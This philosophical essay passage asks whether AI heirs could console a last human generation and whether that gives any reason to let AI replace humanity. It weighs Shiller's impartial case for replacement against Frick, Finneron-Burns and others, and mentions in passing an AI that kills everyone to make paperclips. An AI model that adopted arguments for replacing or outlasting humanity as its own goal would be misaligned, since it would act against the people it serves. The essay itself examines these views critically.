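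Brain mapping and emulation are most advanced in fruit flies. Live Science's *New map of a male fly central nervous system* describes a map, published in September 2026, of more than 166,000 neurons in the brain and nerve cord. In March, Eon Systems had announced what it called an emulation of a fly's brain in a virtual body. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reports that the emulation covers over 125,000 neurons and that the company plans to emulate a mouse brain within two years.

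Mineault (2026) says in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* that nobody has uploaded a fly. A wiring diagram shows how many connections two neurons share, but not exactly how strong those connections are or how each neuron behaves. The 2024 model that Eon built on gives every neuron the same settings. The Russian science newspaper *Troitsky Variant* reports that some of the model's predictions held and others failed when researchers tested them on living flies.

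The simulated fly also can't form long-term memories, according to Cuarto Poder, because the connections in the model never change. A human upload with the same limitation might remember the composer's old quartets but forget every new one it heard. Zanichelli and colleagues don't try to say whether an emulation would be conscious or preserve anyone's personality.

Some people would rather store their brains than wait for uploading. Ámbito's *¿Es posible transferir la mente humana a una computadora para siempre?* describes Nectome, an American company that works on preserving brains with chemicals and cold and hopes future technology could recover some of the information in them. The method doesn't keep a brain working or bring it back to life. But if it preserved enough information, the last generation could leave their brains to AI heirs, who might eventually learn how to upload them. The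 composer would then wake up only if the heirs wanted to meet her.

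## Whether consolation gives a reason to let AI replace humanity

If AI heirs would console the last generation, somebody might conclude that humanity needn't try so hard to avoid having a last generation. Three different claims are easy to run together here:

- AI heirs would be better than no successors.
- AI heirs would be as good as human successors.
- AI heirs would be good enough to justify ending humanity, or failing to protect it.

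We can show that AI heirs are better than nothing by finding something we want that they could supply, such as listeners for the composer. But to show that they are as good as human successors, we must also show that nothing we care about depends on the survivors being human, or that the heirs' advantages make up for what would be lost without humans.

Justifying replacement would require a further, positive reason to make the change. If humans and AI heirs were equally good successors, replacing one with the other would gain nothing and could hurt people who want children. The reason need not be about us. Someone could think that AI heirs would be a poor substitute from our point of view, but that their lives would be so good that we should make way for them. Danaher stops well short of this view and does not claim that we have an overall duty to create artificial offspring.

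The consolation of having AI heirs would work like fire insurance. Insurance leaves a man much better off if his house burns down, but it doesn't give him a reason to set the fire. It may give him a reason to spend less on smoke alarms. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people would lose 100 units of what they care about if nobody came after them, and that AI heirs would restore 60. A measure that cut the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth 1 unit without the heirs and 0.4 with them. So consolation could weaken our reasons to protect humanity, but it would give us a reason to end humanity only if the heirs restored more than 100 units.

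Even the weakening is smaller than it appears from these numbers. Most ways of going extinct would kill billions of people early, and the heirs wouldn't make those deaths any less bad. A catastrophe that killed everybody might also destroy the power stations that the heirs depend on.

### Three kinds of extinction

In *AI and the threat of "human extinction"*, the philosopher Émile Torres (2023) distinguishes several meanings of extinction. Terminal extinction happens if *Homo sapiens* dies out forever. Final extinction happens if it also leaves no successors. Normative extinction happens if we have successors, but they lack something they ought to have, such as consciousness. Torres counts anything that comes after us as a successor, including an AI that killed everyone and then made nothing but paperclips.

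| Future | Terminal? | Final? | Normative? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The infertility scenario | Yes | Yes | No, because there are no successors |
| Infertility, then conscious AI heirs who love our music | Yes | No | Only if successors ought to be human |
| Infertility, then caretaker machines that value nothing | Yes | No | Yes |
| Humans and AI persons living side by side | No | No | No |

Scheffler's infertility scenario is therefore both terminal and final, so people's despair in it can't tell us whether AI heirs would be enough.

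Some writers define humanity broadly enough to include AI heirs. Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, notes that Nick Bostrom defines it as "Earth-originating intelligent life". Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill count as human any descendants of ours with at least comparable moral status, even if they aren't biological. On definitions like these, an AI could kill every member of our species without causing "human extinction". Two people could therefore agree that we must prevent human extinction while one wants to preserve *Homo sapiens* and the other is trying to build its replacement. Calling the heirs human wouldn't comfort anyone who minded that there would be no more children.

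### The impartial case for replacement

Shiller argues for replacement without relying on consolation. He assumes we will be able to give artificial minds any morally relevant feature we choose, including consciousness, and that we could fairly easily leave out vices such as cruelty. He thinks human lives are "quite suboptimal". Our bodies wear out, we want things we can't have, and we need a lot of land and food. If artificial persons could live much better lives on the same resources, he thinks we should let humanity die out and devote those resources to them.

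Shiller defends this by starting from a claim most people accept, that it would be wrong to make ourselves a little richer by wrecking the climate for later generations. Our choice of policy also affects who is born, so the people living in the ruined climate would not otherwise have existed, and we wouldn't have made any of them worse off. If the policy is still wrong, it must be because we chose a worse-off population over a better-off one. Shiller infers that we also have a reason to choose the best-off population we can, if we sacrifice comparatively little by doing so, and that population may be artificial.

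The weakest step in Shiller's argument is the move from avoiding harm to providing benefits. Shiller argues that nearly every far-reaching policy does some harm to future people, so if benefits counted for nothing, we could hardly do anything. But benefits could offset harms without giving us enough reason to abandon a future that was already going to be good. If parents move to a new town for a job, a better school there can make the move reasonable even though their child will miss her friends. It doesn't follow that they should have moved just for the school.

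Shiller also considers whether imperfect lives are better because they contain obstacles to overcome. He replies that we could design artificial persons with whatever obstacles were good for them, and that it would be an amazing coincidence if humans already had just the right amount of misery. This seems right, since we don't teach children to be bad with money so that they will appreciate being solvent later.

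He rules out force and suicide, and imagines each generation having fewer children until no humans are left. He says replacement would be "the good and decent thing" for us to do as a species, but not that anyone should be barred from having children. He expects that the last humans needn't despair, because they would have their artificial descendants for company.

Consolation therefore matters to Shiller's argument because it reduces the harm of dying out. If Scheffler is right, the last few generations could lose confidence in much of what they do, and company alone wouldn't restore it, whether it came from AI heirs or caregiver robots. Shiller needs heirs who could carry on people's work as well as keep them company. He could reply that the harm would last a century or two while the benefits would accumulate for as long as the heirs existed, so even a miserable last generation might be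 a comparatively small harm.

Consolation matters even more on what Torres calls equivalence views, which Torres broadly accepts. These hold that extinction is bad only insofar as the process of dying out causes suffering or cuts lives short. On these views, nothing bad would happen if everyone freely decided not to have children and AI heirs kept them from despairing. But this only removes an objection to dying out, without giving anyone a reason to do it.

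The impartial case for replacing humanity looks strongest when the number of digital people is enormous. Torres, who is critical of this way of thinking, reports an estimate that the universe could hold at least 10<sup>58</sup> of them. If we simply added up happiness, the attachments of eight billion humans would be negligible by comparison. But this gives us a reason to create digital people, not to get rid of biological ones. Our galaxy has at least a hundred billion stars, so digital people could leave us the sun and lose almost nothing. The two populations would compete seriously only if both were confined to the earth, which could hold far fewer digital people.

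Shiller allows that, even on earth, we could keep a token number of humans in small communities for the sake of diversity. If these communities had enough people for a few universities and orchestras, humanity wouldn't be extinct, and much of what Scheffler thinks we depend on could survive. The disagreement would then be about how many humans there should be.

Shiller says sceptics can read his argument as a reason to reject one of its assumptions, and he finds it very reasonable to doubt that we could ever know whether artificial minds were conscious. That doubt seems enough to rule out replacement for now, because we could make up for a delay of a few centuries but not for replacing ourselves with heirs who turned out to feel nothing.

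### Whether humanity has a value of its own

Johann Frick (2017) argues in *On the survival of humanity* that humanity has final value, meaning that it is valuable for its own sake, and that the appropriate response is to sustain it. In *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, Mogensen groups this view with Cohen's conservatism about existing things of value. Frick denies that we should keep humanity going just to increase the number of happy lives. If he is right, the prospect of trillions of happy AI persons doesn't by itself count in favour of replacing us.

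This doesn't dispose of Shiller, who can compare populations of the same size. Frick himself accepts that if a certain number of people are going to exist, it is better for them to be better off, even if that means different people exist. He compares two outcomes for three possible people, where the numbers show how well each life goes and Ω means that the person never exists:

*P* = (5, 3, Ω)

*Q* = (5, Ω, 5)

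He says that *Q* is better. Now suppose the second possible person is a human and the third is an AI. As far as welfare goes, creating the AI is better. Frick can still prefer *P* if humanity's final value outweighs the two-unit difference, but he deliberately takes no stand on how strong our reasons to sustain humanity are.

Finneron-Burns, in *‘Humanity’*, quotes Frick as saying that humanity is special for its capacities, including rational thought, sensitivity to moral reasons, music, science and a sense of history. AI heirs might have all of these. We would still have reason to protect humanity, just as a second Great Sphinx would be no reason to let the first one crumble. But if humanity did end, the heirs would have much of what made it valuable, so Frick's view seems to imply that leaving AI heirs would be better than leaving none.

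Finneron-Burns concludes that a future of intelligent machines without humans would be "no better" than extinction. She thinks humanity consists of human bodies together with reason, culture and flourishing, so it would end if machines replaced us, even if they could do everything we can. To explain why human bodies matter, she appeals to Bernard Williams's distinction between what matters from the point of view of the cosmos and what matters to us, and says it matters to us that those who reason, create culture and flourish are our own kind.

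That supports preferring human successors, but not Finneron-Burns's conclusion that AI heirs would be no better than no successors at all. If the standard is what matters to us, then the composer's wish for listeners and the cosmologist's wish for an answer count too. She could rightly say that the composer and the cosmologist care about something other than humanity, but they would still have good reasons to prefer the future with AI heirs.

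In *Why prevent human extinction?*, Fanciullo (2024) rejects the idea that humanity has final value and would count only the welfare of future lives. He imagines a future in which everyone's life is barely not worth living, and then improves the lives one at a time until all of them are barely worth living. Most of us would think extinction better than the first future and worse than the last. In some of the futures in between, the lives are slightly bad on balance. If humanity has any final value, it could make one of those futures better than extinction, which Fanciullo finds implausible. He thinks defenders of final value can avoid this conclusion only with an arbitrary rule about when that value applies.

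I find the implication easier to accept than Fanciullo does, at least when the balance is barely negative. A village festival can be worth holding even if it gives the villagers slightly more trouble than pleasure. But if he is right, it is much harder to explain on impartial grounds why happy AI heirs would be worse than equally happy humans. However, he sets aside Scheffler's attachment-based reasons, which don't depend on how good the future is overall.

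### Why love resists a better substitute

A woman may expect that if her husband died, she would eventually remarry and be happy. She may even know a man who is kinder and funnier than her husband. Neither thought gives her a reason to leave him, or to stop reminding him to take his heart pills.

If she loved her husband only for his kindness and his jokes, she would have a reason to replace him whenever she met somebody with more of both. But her reasons for keeping him alive are about him in particular, so a second husband couldn't satisfy them, however good he was, though he might meet her need for company. The calculation with 60 units therefore covers only the part of our concern that a substitute could satisfy. Someone who loves humanity can take comfort in AI heirs if humanity dies out and still have every reason to prevent that.

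Humanity differs from a husband in that its members all die and others take their places. Finneron-Burns compares it to a forest, which survives only if new trees keep growing. If a forester replaces each oak in a wood with faster-growing eucalyptus when it dies, a woman who loved the oak wood loses it, even though the hill is never bare, while a neighbour who only wanted a shady place to walk still has one. Likewise, the cosmologist may be satisfied with AI heirs, but someone who loves humanity would mind the change even if it was too gradual for anyone to notice.

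Shiller thinks attachment to our own species leads to bias, as attachment to our own sex or race does. This is a serious charge, because people have often defended racism as natural affection for their own kind. But racism wrongs people who exist, by denying them jobs, votes or safety. AI persons who don't exist lose nothing if we go on having children instead of creating them. The charge would be much stronger if AI persons already existed and we denied them electricity so that there could be more of us.

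Attachments also don't refute the impartial argument. The philosopher Toby Handfield argues that the main reasons for prolonging our species are partial, because they come from the attachments and projects of its last few generations. He expects impartial reasons to eventually favour hastening its end, and thinks our descendants may then face a tragic conflict between the two kinds of reason. If he is right, people who love humanity would have a reason to keep it going, but they might have to admit that the world would be better if they didn't.

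### Successors for an emergency

Lavazza and Vilaça's fallback proposal in *Philosophy & Technology* avoids most of these problems because it requires only that artificial successors be better than nothing.

Somebody would still have to choose which human traits to pass on. Faithful copies of us would inherit our cruelty and our tendency to hold grudges. But if engineers left out whatever they disliked, a few people would be deciding for everyone which parts of humanity deserved to continue. They might agree to remove sadism but disagree about stubbornness, religious faith or a taste for risk. Torres objects to the paper for exploring a kind of "digital eugenics", a phrase borrowed from the physicist Max Tegmark. The comparison with eugenics is a little unfair to a fallback, which wouldn't stop anybody from having children. But it is a reasonable warning about the choice of traits, and one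 response would be to build several kinds of heirs and have people from different traditions raise them.

Some people seem to want AI to replace us even without an emergency. Tech Policy Press's *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity* quotes the virtual reality pioneer Jaron Lanier, who says he meets many people working in AI who believe "it would be good to wipe out people". He says some of them don't want a "bio baby" because it might make them feel attached to the biological world. If he has understood them correctly, they agree with Scheffler that such attachments are strong, and are trying not to form any.

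Lanier's impressions of people he has met can't show how common this view is, even in the AI industry. A survey of the public would be more useful if it asked how much people would pay to reduce the risk of human extinction with AI heirs ready to take over. Asking whether they would accept AI successors wouldn't settle much, since someone might say yes and mean only that they would rather have AI successors than none.
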